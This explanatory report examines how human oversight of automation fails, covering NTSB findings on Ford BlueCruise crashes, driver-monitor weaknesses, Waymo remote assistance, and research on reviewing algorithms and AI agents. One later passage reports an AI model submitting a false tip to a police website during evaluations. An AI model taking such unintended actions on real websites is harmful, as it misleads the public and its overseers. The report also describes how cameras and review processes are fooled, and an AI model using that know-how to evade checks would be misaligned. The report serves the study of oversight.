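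The timer's settings are hard to choose. A driver who checks a mirror or the speedometer also looks away from the windscreen, so a very short timer would go off constantly and people would come to hate it. A long timer lets a car travel hundreds of feet with nobody watching. The designer also has to decide how long a driver must look at the road to reset the timer, and in San Antonio that choice mattered more than the timer's length.

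### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

On the night of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E from San Antonio towards Houston with BlueCruise on. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. The NTSB could not determine why, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, without any braking or steering, and killed the Honda's driver.

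The road was straight, lit and almost empty, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A woman ahead, who was driving manually, had reached the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

The Ford's camera system recorded where its driver looked in the last five seconds. He spent 1.4 seconds on the screen, 0.4 on the road, 1.6 on the screen, 0.4 on the road, 1.0 on the screen and 0.2 on the road. That is four seconds on the screen and one on the road, yet the software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Ford had set it to restart the timer after any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could keep the system quiet by looking away for 4.8 seconds at a time:

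share of time looking away = 4.8 / (4.8 + 0.2) = 96%

This driver's pattern of glances at the screen was dangerous because he looked so little at the road in between. None of the glances was unusually long. NHTSA's guidelines for the design of in-car screens allow up to two seconds for a single glance.

People can recognise a hazard in a fraction of a second when they expect one, but they often miss it when they don't. The NTSB cites an experiment in which half the video clips contained a sudden hazard, and viewers needed no more than 0.45 seconds of video to spot it reliably. In a later experiment, only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, and viewers missed 57 percent of them. Earlier vigilance studies had also found that people miss more signals when signals are rare. A stopped car on an empty motorway at night is much closer to the one-in-a-hundred case.

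The monitor gave two warnings, 29 and eight seconds before the crash. At the second warning, the Honda was just under 900 feet ahead and should have been visible. The driver presumably looked up, since the alert ended, but he was soon looking at the screen again. The alert came early enough to prevent the crash, but it failed because a quick look was enough to end it.

He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and he may have believed it. The airline pilots in Mosier's simulator also falsely remembered making checks. He had more reason than they did to think he had been paying attention, because he had looked up three times in five seconds.

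Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking was on, but it needed a high level of confidence from the camera and radar together, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach that level in such conditions. The driver was therefore almost the only safeguard against hitting a stationary car at that speed. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

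### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E on BlueCruise was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and a second driver had stopped his Hyundai behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died; one was standing beside the cars and the other was probably getting out of his car.

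In the last five seconds before the crash, the camera system recorded the Ford's driver as looking at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before the crash shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and her left hand around a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the wheel. The NTSB thinks the object was probably a phone.

Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Whether the phone was upright or on its side, the software recorded his gaze as directed at the windscreen. When he looked at points just below the windscreen, it correctly recorded his gaze as off the road. The camera faced the driver from the steering column, so it could not detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen. It measured the direction of the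 driver's gaze, and from his seat the phone and the road were in the same direction.

Even with nothing in the way, a gaze tracker cannot rule out the looking without attention that Parasuraman and Manzey described.

This crash is a less clear test of the monitor than the one in San Antonio. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit, and Ford had not designed the camera to detect drunkenness. Phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators could not examine the phone itself. People also use phones and drive drunk in cars without automation. The stopped cars were not easy to avoid, either. The driver ahead of the Ford swerved round them but then lost control and hit the barriers.

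At 71 mph, the Hyundai would have been in view for about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. Ford offered a feature that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruise control, but drivers could use BlueCruise without turning it on, and they could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

### Probable causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB said the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. It blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and on distraction and overreliance. It also faulted Ford in the Philadelphia crash for letting the system run so far above the speed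 limit.

The NTSB asked Ford to change the driver monitor in new cars so that it warns drivers when many short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes a look at the road from a look at a phone in the same line of sight, and times its alerts to reduce how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. It asked NHTSA to require monitors with the same abilities in every new Level 2 car, and the Department of Transportation to provide guidelines for designing such systems.

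Other recommendations concerned data. The main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash and only two seconds of data before the Philadelphia crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called about it. American rules require carmakers to report such crashes but do not require cars to notify the carmaker automatically.

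Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that a Ford spokesperson said the company would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This describes the hardware fairly but does not answer the criticism that working equipment allowed a driver to stop watching the road. NHTSA had cleared Autopilot on similar grounds in 2017.

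Ford had already done much of what the NTSB asked of other carmakers after Williston. Its hands-free BlueCruise system runs only on mapped highways with ramps, and the NTSB called its combination of camera and torque sensing an improvement on torque sensing alone. It is also impossible to tell from two crashes how many others the camera prevented.

### Ratings and rules

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation systems. Its testers checked, among other things, whether a system noticed a driver holding an object like a phone, and whether a weight on the steering wheel could pass for a hand. Of 14 systems, it rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The 11 included BlueCruise, Autopilot and FSD. A year earlier, the magazine Consumer Reports had ranked BlueCruise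 first of 12 systems, in tests that also counted how well each system drove and how easy it was to use.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, has gone further by setting stricter tests for its top scores. The NTSB compared Ford's design with those tests.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
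| Many short looks away | No alert | Alert after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Recorded as attention | Must be detected |

The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. That is well over the 10 seconds in Euro NCAP's test, but a single two-second look at the road would have restarted the count, and the records don't show whether he took one. Even under these rules, a driver could repeatedly look away for 2.9 seconds and back for two without an alert, and so spend 59 percent of the time looking away instead of 96 percent.

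Euro NCAP's scores are voluntary, but European Union law also requires cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the system must warn drivers after they look away for about three and a half seconds, whether the person or the car is steering. UN Regulation No. 171, which many countries outside the United States use to approve driver assistance, also requires Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is looking at the road, escalate their warnings, and bring the car to a stop if the driver does not respond.

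The United States has no such standard. NHTSA has been researching one. After SAE International showed little interest in helping, NHTSA told the NTSB in 2025 that it had the expertise to write the standard alone.

### How drivers adapt

Driver monitoring has to improve as automation improves. In research cited by the NTSB, Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with a newer system, which could steer continuously for longer, than with an older one from the same maker. This resembles the lumberjack effect from the laboratory studies.

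Mueller and colleagues (2024) surveyed owners of three makers' Level 2 systems, none of which makes a car fully self-driving. The share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent to 52 percent, depending on the system. Owners who were more comfortable with this also said they did other things more often while the car drove.

An experiment on a test track showed that getting drivers to watch the road does not ensure that they will intervene. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people drive a car that controlled its steering and speed very reliably and reminded them to watch the road. At the end, the car approached an obstacle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one of the drivers, or 28 percent, crashed into it while looking at it, so even a perfect gaze tracker would have found nothing wrong. They had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

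Another approach is to give drivers more to do. Some systems share the steering with the driver and keep to the lane a little less exactly, so that the driver feels a need to help. The NTSB prefers this to relying on alerts alone, and cites evidence that it keeps drivers more engaged. But it only works with hands on the wheel, so it can't be used in the hands-free systems that Ford and others are selling.

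### How Tesla monitors FSD drivers

Tesla has used the cabin camera as its main check on FSD drivers since 2024, according to Digital Trends (2026). The camera tracks the driver's face and eyes, but the owner's manual says that this monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or a hat or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep, at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway with two children in the car. Owners have also reportedly fooled the camera with plastic dolls' heads. People do get past the check, though a few videos are not enough to establish how often.

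Tesla has meanwhile talked of relaxing its camera monitoring. In December 2025 someone asked Elon Musk on social media whether drivers could text while using FSD, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He didn't specify how long the software will now allow a driver to use a phone. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every American state. Tesla has also said that FSD needs a "fully attentive" driver, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

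Allowing texting only in light traffic would have an obvious weakness, because when the road is quiet, drivers can look away more easily and have less reason to look back. The road in San Antonio was nearly empty, so a driver there would not have expected a stopped car.

### NHTSA's investigations of FSD

NHTSA has two large investigations open into how FSD drives. One began in October 2024 and concerns poor visibility. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and lack the lidar (laser ranging) that many driverless cars use. The software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the picture and alert the driver. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, covering about 3.2 million cars. It was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software failed to warn drivers quickly, according to Associated Press (2026). Tesla told the agency that its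 newer software would have prevented three of the nine.

A missing warning matters because drivers learn to rely on warnings, as Skitka's students relied on their monitor. The students could check accurate gauges, but fog that obscures the cameras' view also obscures the driver's.

The other investigation began in October 2025 and concerns traffic violations, such as running red lights. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports 58 incidents, more than a dozen crashes and fires, and nearly two dozen injuries. NHTSA wants to know whether drivers had any notice of what the car was about to do. If a car waits at a red light and then sets off, an attentive driver may have a second or two to brake before it enters the junction. Supervision could fail in such cases even if the camera confirmed that the driver was watching.

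Companies other than carmakers also supply such systems. Openpilot, software from the American company comma.ai, adds steering and speed control to many existing cars. It works through a device on the windscreen, which has its own camera facing the driver. An investigation into openpilot began in September 2026. Because the carmaker supplies the brakes and sensors and comma.ai supplies the software, it may be harder to establish which company should have prevented a crash.

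### Fairfield and Katy

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into four closed lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. Highway patrol officers had marked the closure with flares and cones while they investigated a fatal crash. The Tesla hit a patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, the 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with the car in Full Self-Driving mode.

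If he was right, the car failed to respond to the flares and to a sleeping driver, five years after NHTSA began investigating Teslas that hit stopped emergency vehicles. But early reports relied only on his word that FSD was on. As Digital Trends pointed out, the car's logs could show whether it was, and the highway patrol had not released the model or the software version.

A crash in Katy, Texas, that June is a reason to wait for the logs. A Tesla Model 3 drove straight past the end of a residential street, crossed a lawn and went through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had been using the self-driving software. He had been, but NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

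On the preliminary evidence, the driver, not the software, made the car go that fast in the Katy crash, so it was not a failure to supervise a machine. The NTSB has not yet said why he pressed the accelerator or given a probable cause. McGee also pressed the accelerator before the Card Sound Road crash, but Autosteer was still steering the car.

Official records, like a driver's statement, can mislead. In September 2026, a Tesla Model X hit a traffic-light pole in Naples, Florida, and a passenger died. Tesla reported Autopilot or FSD as "Verified Engaged", according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* (2026). Because NHTSA uses a 30-second reporting window, the label does not establish whether the system or the driver was steering at impact. Tesla withheld its description of the crash as confidential.

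### Taking the driver out

Google accepted the case for removing the driver after its trial with volunteers, and that case has since become stronger. Torque sensors, cameras, warnings, training and wages have all failed to keep some people watching. A Level 4 car does not depend on anyone watching, which fits Bainbridge's advice on failures that unfold in seconds.

The evidence that cars can operate safely without a human driver comes mostly from Waymo, which carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates of the rate for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million driverless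 miles and reported about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes.

These comparisons avoid some of the faults in Tesla's crash figures. They match cities and road types, and they count outcomes that are hard to leave out of a report, such as serious injuries. The results do not depend on a person at the wheel catching the software's mistakes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar pattern in claims over 25.3 million miles. There were nine for property damage, where it would have expected 78 from human drivers, and two for injury, where it would have expected 26.

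Deaths are still too rare to compare. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have about

127 × 1.2 / 100 ≈ 1.5 deaths

over Waymo's distance. One death more or fewer would change the result completely. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and drove few of these miles on freeways. And the comparison is with people driving by hand, so it cannot say how Waymo's cars would compare with a good Level 2 system and an attentive driver.

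The results apply only to Waymo's design, which uses lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras. In early figures, Tesla's robotaxis, many of which had a safety monitor on board, appeared to crash more often than human drivers. Tesla nevertheless began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), of how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and does not assess how well they drive. Driving ability matters more in a Cybercab than in any other Tesla because a passenger who sees a mistake coming cannot steer away from it.

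### The people who remain

Driverless services still employ people to help the cars from a distance. When a Waymo car's software can't determine with confidence what to do, it sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at the car's camera images and gives advice but does not steer. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in early 2026 that it had about 70 such workers on duty at a time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

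This is a better job for a person than watching a car that hardly ever fails. The worker does not have to notice that something is wrong, because the car sends a request and can usually wait for the answer. But the arrangement depends on the cars not all sending requests at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and some of them stopped and blocked junctions.

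Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting when it needs human help. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Almost any human driver would have known not to move again, but the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over as its safety routine required, dragging her about 20 feet.

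Waymo's trouble with school buses has lasted longer. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. The Austin school district counted about 20 violations in the first months of the school year, some after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December for another software update. More violations followed in January 2026, and the NTSB began its own investigation.

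In one of the January cases, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The worker had only one question to answer and could see the pictures, so neither boredom nor a slow takeover explains the mistake. The human check replaced the car's correct decision with a dangerous one, much as people in the studies of highly reliable aids overruled a machine that was right.

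No child was hurt in the Austin cases. Human drivers pass stopped school buses far more often in total because there are so many more of them than Waymo cars. But a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, unlike one driver's misjudgment. A successful correction would reach the whole fleet just as quickly. In Austin, it took the school district's own bus cameras to show that the early corrections had not worked.

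## Human review of algorithmic decisions and AI agents, 2019 to 2026

The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had its signals off was answering a question rather than watching the road. Many office jobs are now similar. A program recommends which applicant to interview, marks a suspicious spot on a scan or writes code, and a person approves or changes the result.

A reviewer has some advantages over a driver. The case doesn't change during the review, and the reviewer usually has time to look twice or ask a colleague. But the reviewer tends to see the machine's answer before forming their own, has more cases waiting, and may never learn which approvals were mistakes.

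Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science a task of this kind. An AI system had graded 82 student answers. The researchers told the experts that university rules required a human check, and gave them 20 minutes to do it:

20 × 60 / 82 ≈ 15 seconds per answer

Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the kinds of answer the AI graded badly, or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops were meant to produce design ideas, so they didn't measure how many errors participants caught. A university could satisfy its own rule this way and still leave reviewers too little time to read.

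### Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that do this and sorted them into three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
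| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | The EU's data protection law | A token human role is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People follow bad advice and overrule good advice |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

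Human oversight of an algorithm requires the authority to overrule it, an understanding of how it works, and a habit of weighing other information. Judges in several American jurisdictions already had the authority, and they frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing before trial. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

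Green also argues that oversight rules give bad systems legitimacy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

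Human oversight can also shift blame from leaders to their staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives should have checked further, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them the tool. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes the same transfer of blame.

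Green proposes an alternative called institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public would then review both, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not want to remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

Later experiments on discrimination mostly support Green. In a study for the European Commission, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice in about 55 percent of cases, whether the system was discriminatory or programmed to be fair. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, so improving the algorithm reduced bias where adding a human reviewer had not.

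HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled race. If the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time when the advice was most biased.

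### What Green's critics answer

Researchers who defend human oversight accept much of this evidence but think Green draws too general a conclusion from it. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), call the research mixed and set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour (which fatigue can remove), and the intention to do the job properly.

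The conditions help distinguish similar failures. The Detroit detectives had the power to investigate further but did not use it. Zillow's analysts knew that the prices were too high but had no power to stop the software from raising them. Faas's graders had both the knowledge and the power, but very little time to use them.

Gaube and colleagues reply that the person who approves each output should be only one layer of oversight. Developers can look for patterns across thousands of decisions and retrain the system, while compliance officers can enforce legal duties. A radiologist may be unable to tell that a program misses more tumours in one group of patients, but a colleague who studies a year of results could find out. Gaube and colleagues give a good answer to the claim that oversight cannot work, but they concede a lot to Green, who argued that a person at the moment of decision is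 not enough protection. They also warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

Green cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. This is some direct evidence against the blanket claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. To find out whether its own reviewers can do this, an agency would have to test them on its own cases, as Green's proposal would require.

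### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after Green had criticised a draft. The Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include safety components of regulated products, and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

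Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that human overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to name any cognitive bias. They see two weaknesses in the requirement.

The EU AI Act places its specific duty about automation bias on the provider, not on the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. But the bias occurs at the deployer, which decides how many cases each reviewer handles and what happens to someone who disagrees with the machine too often. The Act does require deployers to choose competent overseers.

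The other weakness is that over-reliance is hard to prove. To show that a reviewer relied too much on a system, a regulator needs to know what the reviewer should have decided. A missed tumour eventually shows up, but there may be no agreement on whether an official should have granted an application. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards that will fill in the Act's details should refer to current research on automation bias.

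A provider could also meet the duty to make people aware of automation bias and still leave most of the bias uncorrected. In Skitka's experiment, students who learned about automation bias followed fewer bad instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. In the University of Washington study, bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations.

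Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals when both members relied on the same monitor. However, EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities. A wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit could therefore fall within the exemption.

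The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as education and asylum. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry body.

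### People plus AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gave the best early summary of how well people and AI decide together. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly

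g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

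| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for judging when the AI was wrong.

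These experiments used mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. People and AI also did better when they handled different parts of a task than when they worked on it together.

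The evidence on whether AI explanations help people is less settled. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and Green cites experiments in which they led people to trust wrong answers more. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. That may be because generative AI gives better explanations, or because the studies with explanations differed from the rest in other ways. This kind of analysis cannot separate the two possibilities.

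AI agents found, read and coded the 420 papers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 at each stage, so the analysis relies on limited human review. It also covers only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models. Comparing results with the better of the person or the AI is a strict test, because an employer often doesn't know in advance which will do better, and choosing the winner afterwards favours whichever was lucky.

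Even so, the arithmetic of review explains why a person can make a good system worse. A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

(share of answers that are wrong × share of those the reviewer corrects) > (share that are right × share of those the reviewer spoils)

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, the reviewer can wrongly overrule up to one in eight of its correct answers before the review adds more errors than it removes. If the AI is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the limit is about one in a hundred. So as an AI improves, a reviewer who used to reduce errors can start to increase them, even if the reviewer is as accurate as before.

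The formula and most of the experiments treat every error as equally serious. A hospital may reasonably keep a reviewer who introduces several minor errors but catches one that would have killed a patient. It would need to record the severity of errors as well as their number to know whether it has such a reviewer.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. They gave the radiologists a suggested rating for each mammogram and told them it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

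| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped more here than in the cockpit studies, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. A wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring points on the scale can lead to the same treatment. The advice was also wrong 30 percent of the time, a much higher rate than a hospital would accept from a real product. If errors had been rarer, the radiologists would have had even less reason to be suspicious.

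A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* raised a different worry, that doctors who use AI may become less skilled at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. The centres still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

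Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients beforehand and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a range of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This does not prove deskilling, because the researchers did not assign patients to the earlier or later period at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed. In the later period the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of the examinations they did with AI, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. Trials have usually found that such software raises detection, so something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of procedures. The doctors seem more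 likely to have changed their habits, searching the screen less actively because they had come to expect a prompt.

Randomised experiments in programming support the same conclusion. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and were not significantly faster on average. These developers had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, but either would leave them less able to review an AI's code.

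### Checking the work of an AI agent

An AI agent works towards a goal with little direction, taking many steps such as editing files, running programs or using websites. Someone reviewing its work has a finished product and a long record of how the agent made it to examine, whereas a radiologist reviewing one suggestion can look at the same scan the software used.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several described carrying on a conversation with an agent, approving steps and asking for fixes, without thinking about the content. Some did this deliberately when a task was unimportant, while others noticed they had done it only later, for example when the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

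The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

They fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent faults for which there were results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers also traced where each failed attempt went wrong.

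| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes. Very few skipped checking altogether. The most common reason they missed a fault was that they checked in a general way, by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault but failed to see what it meant.

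Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Eye-movement measures did not reliably distinguish good checking from bad, much as Ford's camera had rated an inattentive driver as attentive. Time spent was a better indicator, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

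The figures depend on the faults the researchers chose, and detection ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Some participants said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. But two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone using a good commercial agent.

Sometimes oversight fails because nobody is checking, rather than because a reviewer judges badly. In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic found when it reviewed its past evaluations and internal use of Claude. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

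### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight of agents will get worse by itself because "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors have to follow an agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee the consequences, all faster than is comfortable. They receive so many requests for permission that they begin to approve them without reading. Because the agent does the work, they get less practice at it and become worse at judging it.

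Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions, which adds a problem that Bainbridge could not have foreseen in 1983. If tired users approve confident summaries and simple-looking plans, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will produce more of both, making careful review less likely. This can happen without any developer intending it.

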